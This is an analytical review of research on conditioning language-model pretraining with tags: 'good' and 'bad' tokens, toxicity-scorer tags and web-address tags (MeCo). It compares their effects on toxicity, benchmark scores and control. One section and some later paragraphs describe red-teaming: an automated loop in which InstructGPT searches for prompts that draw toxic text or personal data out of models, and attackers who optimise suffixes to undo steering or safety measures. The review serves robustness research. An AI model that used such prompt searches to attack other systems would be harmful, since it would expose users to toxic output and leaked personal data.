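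PaLM 2's tokens seem to have depended on Perspective, the same scorer NVIDIA used. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), a study of bias in PaLM 2, notes that Google's technical report mentions Perspective scores in connection with the model's training. The researchers ran Perspective on 12,700 texts from their study and found that its scores correlated with the safety ratings that Google's service returned. The ratings also had flaws. In one printed example, a text that begins "They control the media and the banks" is rated "low" for toxicity. The researchers conjecture that such errors come from Perspective. Their evidence is indirect, because it concerns the ratings rather than the effect of tokens in pretraining, and two classifiers can agree without one having learned from the other.

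### Dependence on one scorer

Perspective defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A politely written guide to fraud is not toxic in this sense, so it could well receive the non-toxic tag.

Perspective is also less reliable on text written by models. Gehman and colleagues themselves judged 100 documents written by people and 100 texts from GPT-2. Their agreement with Perspective was 88% on the human text and 80% on the GPT-2 text, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Prabhumoye and colleagues justified relying on Perspective alone by citing a correlation of 0.97 from other work, but that figure may compare averages over whole models rather than single texts.

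Google also updates the service. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the ranking of models on a public leaderboard changed when researchers used the service to rescore the models' saved outputs in April 2023. A tag may therefore not match the score that the same text would get a year later.

Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a loss of shared measurement infrastructure. After the closure, nobody will be able to use the API to score a new corpus for toxicity tags, as NVIDIA did, or to repeat NVIDIA's tests.

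### What model developers have reported since

No report on a general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe toxicity tags in pretraining, apart from research models built to test the method. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers score documents in nine languages with their own classifiers and remove the most toxic 5% in each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and safety training after pretraining. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes labeling a very small model's data for quality, density of knowledge and difficulty, with three levels each, and using the labels to choose the data for each training stage.

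Tags for a text's source are easier to find. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash is the clearest case in a general-purpose model, and the practice is established for code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists a special token for the repository name. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a training stage between pretraining and post-training that starts every code file with its repository name and path and masks that header from the loss.

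An earlier survey supports this. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 reports and sorted developers' methods for handling harmful pretraining data into eight groups, such as toxicity classifiers, word lists and blocked web addresses. None of the groups is tagging, but the researchers were looking for filters and may have missed it. The closest case they describe is Llama 3, for which they report that Meta detected toxic text without removing it and used the information in a later step.

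However, a report that doesn't mention tags is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use them. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no strategy for harmful pretraining data, and find that recent reports give only generic descriptions.

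## "Good" and "bad" tokens: pretraining with human preferences (2023)

NVIDIA's team compared tags with filtering and with methods that steer a finished model. They left open whether there was a better way to use a scorer, and whether the tags must be present from the start of pretraining. Korbak and colleagues studied both questions in February 2023. They tested five ways of using the same scores on three kinds of undesirable text, and found that conditional pretraining with a "good" and a "bad" token worked best overall. They then compared it with models in which the two tokens were introduced only late in training. Castillo and colleagues present their 2026 model as an extension of this method from two tags to several hundred.

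### One token per sentence

Korbak and colleagues first split every document into segments, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in Python code. A scorer gives each segment $x^i$ a reward $R(x^i)$, a number that is higher for more desirable text. If the reward reaches a threshold t, the token "good" goes in front of the segment, and otherwise "bad" does. The model then learns by maximum likelihood from the document with its tokens, so training maximises

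$$\log p(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $c^i$ is the token in front of segment i.

Tagging each sentence works much better than tagging each document, partly because sentence tags can carry more information. The documents in the toxicity experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens. By the entropy argument above, a two-valued tag can lower the total loss by at most 0.69, or 0.0004 per token for a document of that length. With one tag for each sentence of, say, 20 tokens, the limit is 0.035 per token, 85 times as high. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring sentences usually get the same tag, but training can still push the model much harder to use sentence tags.

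Another reason is that Detoxify, the toxicity classifier that Korbak and colleagues used, was trained mostly on short online comments, so it should be more reliable on a sentence than on a long web page.

Short segments also waste less good text. If the one toxic sentence in the forum thread scores 0.9 for toxicity and the fifty harmless ones score 0.0005 each, the thread averages 0.018, which is 23 times the limit that Korbak and colleagues set for a whole document when they tested filtering. A document tag would mark all 51 sentences "bad", while sentence tags would mark the fifty harmless ones "good".

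The researchers left a random 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved their measure of general ability and barely changed how clean the output was.

The researchers started each generation with the marker that opens a document, followed by "good", and set the probability of "bad" to zero. For Python, the model could write a new "good" before each line, and they deleted these tokens afterwards. For the two tasks in ordinary text, they blocked both tokens, so only the first sentence had a tag. The later sentences had none, which the model had seen only in the 1% of cases where tags were left out in training. This probably weakened the control.

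### Three tasks and their scorers

Each task has its own scorer. The last column gives the threshold that a segment must meet to be "good".

| Task | Scorer | What lowers the reward | Threshold for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | Detoxify, a classifier with 124 million parameters | Probability that the text is toxic | At most 0.056% |
| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, which combines search patterns with a network that recognises names | Items found per character | No items found |
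| Follow PEP 8, the style guide for Python | pycodestyle, a program that checks code against the guide | Violations per character | No violations |

Korbak and colleagues list the toxicity threshold as 0.00056, without a minus sign, although their rewards are negative probabilities. It presumably means a toxicity probability of 0.056%. This limit is so strict that many harmless sentences must have been tagged "bad". Tagging can tolerate such mislabeling, as the arithmetic on scorers showed.

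The personal information scorer uses Scrubadub, whose patterns find email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and similar items. Its name recogniser also finds people, places and organisations. If all of these count as personal information, as the description implies, a sentence that mentions Paris is "bad", and the model learns to avoid names, which is a much broader restriction than privacy requires.

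All the models use the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the best amount for a model of that size according to the scaling laws of the time. The training text for toxicity and personal information was 1.95 million documents sampled from the Pile, a public collection of mixed text. For code, it was 1.5 million Python files.

### Four other ways to use the scores

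Korbak and colleagues compared the tokens with four other training objectives, besides standard pretraining:

- Filtering drops every document whose average reward is below a threshold, and trains for several passes over the rest until it reaches the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training learns normally from good segments, but in bad segments it lowers the probability of each token that occurs.
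- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) multiplies each segment's loss by exp(R/β), where β is a constant, so that text with a low reward counts for less.
- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) does the same, but first subtracts the model's own estimate of the reward, so text counts for more when it is better than expected.

The weighted regressions used a weak version of this idea. For toxicity, the constant β in RWR was 1 and the lowest possible reward is −1, so the most abusive sentence still counted 37% as much as a perfectly clean one. For personal information, β was 10, so a 100-character sentence with two phone numbers, which has a reward of −0.02, gets a weight of exp(−0.002), or 0.998. Unless Korbak and colleagues rescaled the rewards first, this was almost the same as standard pretraining. They had tuned β, so perhaps no setting would have done well, but RWR's poor results are weak evidence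 against reweighting in general.

### How much undesirable text remained

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model without a prompt, using settings that favour likely tokens. The scorer that had produced the training tags then assigned rewards to the texts. The misalignment score is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

The average probability of toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, was 0.0141 for the standard model's text and 0.0011 for text from the model with "good" and "bad" tokens, about thirteen times lower. Both averages are small because most unprompted text is harmless. Toxicity in the worst outputs fell by a similar factor.

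The score of 0.0011 is still about twice the limit for "good" training sentences. Part of the gap may come from scoring whole texts instead of sentences, and part from the missing tags after the first sentence. The score also fell throughout training with no sign of levelling off, so the model was still learning.

Filtering was the closest alternative to the tokens, ranking first or second on all three tasks and beating them on Python style. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but helped only slightly with personal information and code style. The two regression methods barely improved on standard pretraining.

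To check what the models had lost in exchange, Korbak and colleagues measured how far each was from GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020. They sampled N = 4,096 texts of up to 64 tokens from GPT-3 and calculated

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT-3}}, \pi) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{\pi(x_n)}$$

where π is the small model. This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and it grows as the small model assigns less probability to what GPT-3 writes. For code they used a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's model for programming, instead of GPT-3. The measure favours models trained in the standard way, as GPT-3 was, and Korbak and colleagues point this out themselves.

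On toxicity, the model with tokens had the lowest misalignment score and the lowest divergence of the five methods. It was also the only method that no other method beat on both measures at once on any of the three tasks. Filtering had the largest divergence on personal information and on code. Its repeated passes over a smaller set of documents may have contributed as much to this as the loss of the undesirable ones.

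### Language and programming benchmarks

The divergence is an indirect measure, so Korbak and colleagues also tested the models on tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the model with tokens was slightly more accurate than the standard one for both text tasks. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they trained each model further on eight of the tasks and averaged the test scores:

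| Objective in pretraining | Toxicity models | Personal information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| "Good" and "bad" tokens | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network of the same size without any pretraining scored 53.4, and most of the averages have a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.9. The tokens therefore lowered scores little, if at all. Filtering lowered them only slightly more, by about a point, which is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that filtering out all undesirable text "severely handicaps" a model.

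On toxicity, RWR scored 58.2, barely better than no pretraining. Its batch size there was 1,024, against 64 for the standard model, so it made a sixteenth as many updates on the same data. On personal information, where RWR also used a batch size of 64, it scored 70.1. The batch size probably explains more of the low score on toxicity than the objective does, though Korbak and colleagues chose it because it gave the best training loss.

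The tokens did worst on code. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with tests, and the usual measure is whether at least one of 10 or 100 attempts at a problem passes. Every model trained with scores did worse than the standard model, except that filtering matched it with 100 attempts. Filtering, AWR and RWR all equalled or beat the tokens. Filtering also had the best style score, so a developer would have little reason to prefer tokens for this task. Yet filtering had been the most damaged model as measured by divergence from Codex, so divergence seems a poor guide to whether code works.

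The tokens also reduced the variety of words across a model's texts, and filtering did so to a lesser degree. Some loss is expected if the model follows the "good" token, since the "good" class is narrower than the whole corpus. Models trained with the other three objectives kept the variety but repeated words slightly more often within a text. None of these effects was severe.

### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

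Text without a prompt is an easy test, so Korbak and colleagues also let another model search for prompts that would bring out the undesirable behaviour. They used InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, in an automated loop:

1. Score every new prompt in a pool by generating 512 responses from the model under attack and averaging their misalignment scores.
2. Draw four prompts from the pool, favouring those that scored highest.
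3. Show these four to InstructGPT as examples, ask for more of the kind, and add 20 of its answers to the pool.

They ran the search for ten rounds and repeated it ten times for each model and task. The toxicity pool started with some of the hardest prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection, and the pools for the other two tasks started with handwritten prompts.

The models with tokens and the filtered models were the most robust overall. On toxicity and personal information, the pool's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower for the model with tokens than for the standard model. Unlikelihood training was again erratic, by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information, where it did worse than standard pretraining. Scores kept rising from round to round for every method, so a longer search would have found prompts with higher scores.

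The single most effective prompts give a less favourable picture than the averages. Korbak and colleagues print the best few for the standard model and for the model with tokens, with the average score of the responses:

| Task | Best prompt against the standard model | Best prompt against the model with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

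On two of the three tasks, the search found a stronger prompt against the model with tokens. The Python figures are hard to interpret, because the scorer rated the prompt together with the response and a badly formatted prompt raises the score by itself. The personal information figures don't have this problem. The prompt was a list of five invented email addresses with the same ending, and the model evidently went on listing addresses, although no "good" sentence in its training had contained one that Scrubadub could find. The prompt resembled "bad" text so clearly that it overrode the "good" tag.

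InstructGPT could write only the text after the tag. Korbak and colleagues began every adversarial prompt with "good" and kept the probability of "bad" at zero, so the experiment did not test an adversary who can choose the tag.

### Tagging from the start or only at the end

To test whether the tokens need to be present throughout pretraining, Korbak and colleagues took copies of each standard model saved 50% and 90% of the way through pretraining. They continued training these copies on the remaining data with each of the five objectives. All models saw the same number of tokens in the same order and differed only in when training began to use the scores.

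The model trained with tokens from the start had the lowest misalignment score on all three tasks. The gap was large on toxicity and personal information and smaller on code style. For personal information, Korbak and colleagues report scores of 0.0013 with tokens from the start, 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through training, and 0.0023 when it was added only for the last stretch.

The paper gives inconsistent lengths for that last stretch. The setup description gives 1.66 billion tokens of later training in one case and 300 million in the other, while the results text gives 1.6 billion and 3.3 billion. The setup description must be right, since 3.3 billion tokens is the length of the entire run and the figure labels (330 million) agree with it. The text also calls the early start "two to three times more effective" than the 300-million-token version, but 0.0023 is 1.8 times 0.0013.

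A finished model has no "good" or "bad" control tokens in its vocabulary, so Korbak and colleagues also had to add them when they introduced the tokens late. They set each one's initial representation to the average of all the others plus a little noise. Even so, the model got worse on both alignment and ability for about the first 100 million tokens of training, a third of the 300-million-token run. Some of the gap may therefore come from adding new symbols to a trained network, which would not affect a developer who used a tag in ordinary words or a different method of correction.

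The late models were also less robust to adversarial prompts. On personal information, it took ten rounds of adversarial prompt search to bring the early model to the score that a late model had after one. On toxicity, the early model always beat the 300-million-token late model and tended to beat the 1.66-billion-token one.

This comparison favoured late training in one respect. Even the shorter run used about 10% of all tokens for it, while the instruction-tuning work that Korbak and colleagues cite used between 0.2% and 1.6%. In another respect it favoured pretraining, because the late training was very different from the post-training that developers use for assistants. The models trained on more web text with the same scores, with no written examples of good answers, no refusals and no comparisons by human raters. Korbak and colleagues did try reinforcement learning with a penalty for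 straying from the original model, which was then the standard method, but left it out because it did worse than their supervised runs. That result came from a 124-million-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about how reinforcement learning would compare in a model large enough to be an assistant.

The conclusions have become more cautious. The paper's abstract claims that feedback in pretraining gives "much better" results than "learning and then unlearning undesirable behavior." Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), claims only that feedback from the very start "tends to be more effective" than feedback during supervised fine-tuning alone, which is as much as the experiment supports.

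### Size, scorer and the unit of filtering

The case for an early start depends on how its advantage changes with model size, which Korbak and colleagues could not test because all their models have 124 million parameters. They argue that larger models resist forgetting more. If so, late correction should fall further behind as models grow. But larger models also learn new tasks from fewer examples, so it is just as possible that they would learn the two new tokens quickly and close the gap.

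Detoxify scored both the training data and the models' outputs. This doesn't favor the model with tokens or the filtered model over the other, but it favors both over the standard model, because the abuse that Detoxify misses doesn't count against them. The factor of thirteen therefore measures only the reduction in what Detoxify can detect, and the reduction in what a human reader would object to could be much smaller.

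Tagging may have outperformed filtering partly because it labeled single sentences, while the filter kept or dropped entire documents. Korbak and colleagues did not test a filter that removes single sentences.

Later work on finer filters suggests that the unit does matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models trained on data from which a classifier had removed individual tokens about medicine. These models were only slightly worse than a model trained on unfiltered data at telling medical text from other text, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Token-level filtering also made the models easier to control on medicine, while document-level filtering made them harder to control. Tags still have one advantage, since filters don't allow fine control when there are several unwanted subjects.

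### Later tests on larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the five-way comparison, or the sentence-by-sentence "good" and "bad" tokens, in a model with a billion parameters or more. Later experiments have tested parts of this work.

Desirable tags have also lowered toxicity in larger models. NVIDIA's toxicity prefixes worked in an 8.3-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues repeated the test without prompts on a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with web addresses as tags, using the same number of texts, sampling settings and classifier. With Wikipedia's address in front, the model's texts were significantly less toxic than those of a standard model. Detoxify was not used to choose these tags, so the result avoids the circularity of the original test. However, web addresses are a different kind of tag, and Gao and colleagues did not study what happens after post-training.

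It is less settled whether tags work better when taught during pretraining than when taught later. Castillo and colleagues trained a model with tags throughout pretraining. They also took Pythia-2.8B, an open model pretrained in the standard way, and taught it in post-training to follow a steering signal in its prompt. One version of the Pythia model followed the signal more strongly than the model pretrained with tags. However, the model pretrained with tags kept more of the steering effect when an attacker optimised a suffix to undo it. This agrees with what Korbak and colleagues found under adversarial prompts, but the model pretrained with tags also had a separate input for them and a different pretraining corpus, so timing is only one of several possible causes.

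Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced a set of safety measures, including a tag for harmful text, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. Until then, each model saw only safe text. When generation used the tag, the models that had it from the start were the safest on plain harmful requests. However, the models that started at 20% or 60% were significantly more robust against suffixes that an attacker had optimised for each model. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, starting at 20% or 60% often made models safer on plain harmful requests too.

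The effect of the tag alone is hard to isolate because Sam and colleagues changed the other measures along with it, and the models that started earlier also saw more of the safety data. On plain requests, an early start is still better if the developer always supplies the tag, which fits the 2023 results, where every model with tokens had "good" in front of its output. On adversarial prompts the two experiments disagree, since in 2023 the models with tokens from the start were more robust on toxicity and personal information. An early start was often worse in the 1.7-billion-parameter models when the tag was missing, a case Korbak and colleagues did not report for their models.

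## Web addresses as tags, then a phase without them: MeCo (2025)

Most people prompt a language model without adding tags, so a model pretrained with tags also has to work without them. In January 2025, Gao and colleagues at Princeton University proposed tagging every document for most of pretraining, then finishing on untagged text. They call the method MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown. The peer-reviewed version appeared that July at ICML, a machine learning conference.

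MeCo's main aim was to help a model learn more from the same amount of text, and control was secondary. The paper's example is Tim Cook, the chief executive of Apple. The web has biographies of him and also memes saying that "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and standard pretraining treats both as the same kind of evidence. A page's web address is a good clue to which kind it is, and most large web collections already record it.

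### The two phases

1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line. The prefix contains only the site's domain name, without the rest of the address. The loss covers the document's tokens and leaves out the prefix.
2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model reads ordinary documents with no prefix.

The cooldown continues the same run, so the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, keeps its running averages of recent gradients for each parameter. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also carries over. Gao and colleagues lower it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so it is already down to about 12% of the peak when the cooldown starts. The cooldown therefore has 10% of the tokens but only about 2% of the learning rate summed over the run, which makes it a gentle adjustment of a nearly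 finished model.

In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues trained models of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a web corpus already filtered for quality. The cooldown used documents the model had not yet seen. They then tested each model on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, covering school science, common sense, popular misconceptions and similar subjects, and averaged the ten accuracies. Each prompt had five worked examples before the question and, unless stated otherwise, no web address.

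### What happens without a cooldown

The table compares four ways of mixing tagged and untagged text, with the ten-task average and two of the tasks.

| Training text | Average | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All untagged (standard) | 55.7 | 42.7 | 64.8 |
| All tagged | 50.3 | 28.8 | 37.2 |
| 90% tagged, 10% untagged, mixed throughout | 56.4 | 43.1 | 63.7 |
| 90% tagged, then 10% untagged (MeCo) | 56.7 | 44.1 | 63.8 |

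The model that saw only tagged text lost 5.4 points, and the two tasks in the table account for about three quarters of that. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, it did little better than guessing. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, it lost only 1.4 points, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, it gained 5.8. The model probably had the knowledge but handled the prompts badly, since every training document had started with an address and none of the test prompts did. If it had learned less, it would probably have lost similar amounts on most tasks.

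Leaving a tenth of the text untagged is enough to fix this, and most of the benefit returns even if that tenth is spread over the whole run. MeCo beat the mixture by only 0.3 points, with one run of each. The mixture is also more practical, because every checkpoint saved during training works without tags, whereas a MeCo run has to finish its cooldown first. In an independent test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) did not reproduce MeCo's gain but found that mixing in addresses throughout training did help.

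The cooldown should not be too long. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the run untagged, the average scores were 56.7, 56.8 and 56.2. The drop at 30% may be partly due to the model seeing fewer tagged documents, but the extra untagged text may also undo some of the gain from tagging. *KoCo* (2026), which proposes a richer kind of tag, reports that the finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model's benchmark scores fell after further training on 100 GB of untagged DCLM text. Restarting training on a finished model can do harm by itself, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of leaving out the tags.

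### Where "33% less data" comes from

Gao and colleagues also trained a standard model on 240 billion tokens, and it scored 56.7, the same as MeCo with 160 billion. MeCo used a third less text and a third less computing time, 1,536 hours on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) compared with 2,304.

The figure depends on when in training it is measured. Gao and colleagues tested both models every 16 billion tokens, giving each MeCo checkpoint its own cooldown. MeCo was 0.3 points ahead after 80 billion tokens, 1.5 ahead after 144 billion and 1.0 ahead at the end. It reached the standard model's final score of 55.7 between 112 and 128 billion tokens, a saving of 20% to 30%.

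The curve is also nearly flat by then. The standard model needed 80 billion more tokens to gain one point, so an error of 0.1 in either average changes the estimated saving by about 8 billion tokens, or 3% of the longer run. The saving is probably real and large, but the 33% figure is too precise.

Although the two models tied at 56.7, the standard model with more data predicted unseen text better, with a perplexity of 12.9 against MeCo's 13.3. MeCo was even slightly worse than the standard model with the same amount of data (13.2). Gao and colleagues conclude, as earlier studies had, that perplexity is an unreliable guide to performance on tasks.

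Most of MeCo's one-point gain came from two tasks. It scored 5.2 points higher than the standard model on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and 3.3 points higher on TruthfulQA. On the other eight tasks it gained only 0.2 points on average, while training the standard model on the extra 80 billion tokens raised its average by 0.5 points.

The standard model's score on TruthfulQA fell from 39.1 to 35.2 between 16 and 160 billion training tokens, so a higher score on this test does not necessarily mean that a model learned more.

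Gao and colleagues also compared MeCo with filtering. They trained a standard model on the best 70% of a pool of DCLM text, as chosen by a quality classifier, and the average rose by 0.3 points to 56.0. The same classifier had already been used to produce DCLM, so it had little left to remove. They claim only that a developer who has already filtered can still gain from adding addresses, not that addresses generally beat filtering.

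The gain from MeCo also depends on other training choices. Developers pack several documents into one long training sequence, and by default the model can look back from one document into the unrelated ones before it. Gao and colleagues switched this off, which made training 25% faster and raised the standard model's score from 55.0 to 55.7. MeCo scored 56.6 with the default setting and 56.7 with it off, so the change reduced its advantage from 1.6 points to 1.0. Gao and colleagues suggest that an address in front of each document helps the model cope with the unrelated text before it.

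### Model sizes and corpora

MeCo beat standard pretraining in all six settings that Gao and colleagues tried:

| Parameters | Corpus | Tokens | Standard | MeCo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |
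| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.8 |

They trained one model per setting because pretraining is expensive. To estimate the noise, they took the standard 1.6-billion model at 90% of its run and finished training it three times on different text. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This estimate leaves out variation from the first 90% of training and from the network's random starting values, so the true noise is probably larger, and the smallest model's gain of 0.2 could be due to chance.

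The consistency of the gains is more convincing than any single row. If addresses made no difference, six gains in six independent comparisons would happen by chance once in 64 tries. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (*Beyond URLs*, 2025) later trained three models per setting with full addresses mixed in throughout training and also found a one-point gain, from 46.7 to 47.7 on nine tasks.

Gao and colleagues interpret the results as showing a larger gain for models above a billion parameters, though they call the trend noisy. The table hardly supports a trend, since the gain is largest at 1.6 billion. The 8-billion run is the least informative of the four. Training was unstable at the usual learning rate, so they lowered it, and they had the resources to train on only half as many tokens. The resulting model performed worse than the 3-billion one. The experiments don't show what web addresses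 would do for a large model trained on trillions of tokens. All three corpora are also in English.

Two tasks, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, improved in every row of the table, and both test school science. Scores on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, fell in four of the six rows. Web addresses may therefore help mainly with learning facts, though ten tasks are too few to be sure.

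### Random strings work as well as addresses

Gao and colleagues tested what the model learns from web addresses by replacing them with other tags and retraining the 1.6-billion-parameter model for each one. For comparison, the standard model's average is 55.7.

| Tag | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name (MeCo) | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
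| Last part of the domain name | org | 56.2 |
| Domain name for the most frequent 0.2% of sites | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Domain name for the most frequent 2% of sites | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Random string for each site | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

Even a tag as short as "org" or "com" gave half of the gain, although thousands of unrelated sites share each ending. Full addresses did no better than domain names, though they often contain the page's title.

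The tests with frequent sites measure how much the addresses of small sites contribute. Wikipedia, the largest site in DCLM, supplies only 0.26% of its documents. The top 0.2% of sites, each with more than about 1,000 documents, make up 42% of the corpus, and the top 2%, each with more than about 100, make up 65%. Naming only the sites in either group gave about two thirds of the full gain, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the model also learns from the addresses of small sites. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on differences of 0.3 and 0.4 points between single runs, and naming the top 2% was no better than naming the top 0.2%.

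The most surprising result came from using random strings as tags. Each site got its own string, so all pages from en.wikipedia.org still shared a tag, but the model could learn what the string stood for only from the pages tagged with it. The model still scored 56.7, which suggests that a shared tag showing which documents belong together is enough for the gain, without meaningful words such as "news" or "physics" in the address.

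This result also rules out the explanation that an address makes a page easier to predict by containing words that appear on it, because a random string contains no such words.

The Princeton experiments did not include a control in which every document got its own unrelated string, so their results alone don't show whether the gain comes from the grouping or just from having a prefix. Fan and colleagues, whose study failed to reproduce MeCo's gain, tried something close to this control. They put an empty pair of markers in front of every text, and it had no effect on the average.

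Random strings work as tags during training, but they should be of little use to anyone who wants to steer the model by inventing an address. A string that never occurred in training corresponds to no site, and a known string is useful only to someone with the list matching strings to sites. Gao and colleagues report no steering tests on this model.

### Topics written by a model

For text without a web address, the researchers tried generating a tag with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used up to the first 1,024 tokens of each document to generate a short phrase such as "gaming forum". Tagging documents by topic worked as well as tagging them by source, with a score of 56.6.

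The labelling took about 1,500 GPU hours, nearly as many as pretraining the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Together they took more than the 2,304 GPU hours that the standard model needed to reach 56.7 by training on more text, so Gao and colleagues call the method impractical and include it only for analysis.

That conclusion depends on the size of the model, however. The compute needed for labelling grows with the amount of text, but not with the size of the model trained on it. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens took 3,905 hours, and labelling that much text would have added about a fifth. For a much larger model, labelling would be a small part of the total compute, and the developer could reuse the labels for the next model.

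### Two hypotheses about why it works

Gao and colleagues offer two preliminary explanations for why the tags help. The first is that the model learns which sources or topics are useful and prioritises them, in effect adjusting the mixture of its own training data. Developers can improve a model by adjusting that mixture by hand, and in an earlier experiment, putting a special token before invented biographies helped a model memorise them. The second explanation is that the tags help the model form a more structured representation of the corpus, without distinguishing better groups from worse ones.

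The results with random strings are consistent with both explanations. A model could learn that pages tagged with a certain string are full of reliable facts, or it could just learn to distinguish those pages from others.

The other evidence is mixed. The steady improvement on school science supports the first hypothesis, since a model that concentrates on fact-rich sources should do better on these questions. But if that hypothesis is right, addresses should help most where there is the most bad text to ignore. A quality classifier selected DCLM from RefinedWeb, so DCLM should contain less bad text, yet the gains on the two were about the same, 1.0 and 0.8. The results are too noisy for this to count heavily against the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues did not test either explanation directly, and they list the lack of a known mechanism among the limits of their work.

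### Steering with an invented address

After the cooldown, the model works without an address but still responds to one. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each of the ten tasks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for Social IQA, a test of social common sense. They avoided trial and error so as not to fit the addresses to the test questions. With the address in front of the prompt, MeCo's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model's rose from 55.7 to 55.8. But MeCo's ARC-Easy score fell by 1.5 points under an address meant for science quizzes.

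A half-point difference is small, but these prompts also included five worked examples, which already show the model what kind of text it is reading. By the entropy argument made earlier, a tag then adds less information. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on four tasks without examples, using the addresses of two real sites, the trivia site factmonster.com and 4chan.

| Address in front of the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
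|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 7.3 points higher with the trivia address than with 4chan's. The trivia address added 6.2 points, and 4chan's lowered the score by 1.1. The paper's introduction attributes a 6-point gain on commonsense questions to the invented factquizmaster.com, but in the detailed results that gain comes from the real factmonster.com. The best evidence for an invented address is therefore the modest gain with five examples.

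Gao and colleagues also repeated Korbak and colleagues' unprompted toxicity test, and describe MeCo's toxicity with Wikipedia's address as several-fold lower than that of the standard model without an address. The Wikipedia address lowered the standard model's toxicity too, but by less. Web pages are full of links, so even a model trained without tags can learn what kind of text tends to appear near a Wikipedia address, and the tagged training accounts for the extra reduction in MeCo.

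This was an easy test because no prompt conflicted with the address. CTRL's Wikipedia code had little effect when the prompt was ordinary web text, and Gao and colleagues did not test prompts of that kind.

### Why the cooldown leaves the tags working

The cooldown is unlikely to make the model forget much of what it learned about the tags. It trains the model only on untagged documents, to predict text with nothing in front of it, p(x). This doesn't contradict what the model learned about p(x | c), the text that follows a given address. Some forgetting could still occur because the same parameters serve both purposes, but the updates at the end of the run are small. Gao and colleagues report no steering results from before the cooldown, so one can't tell whether it weakened the tags a little or not at all.

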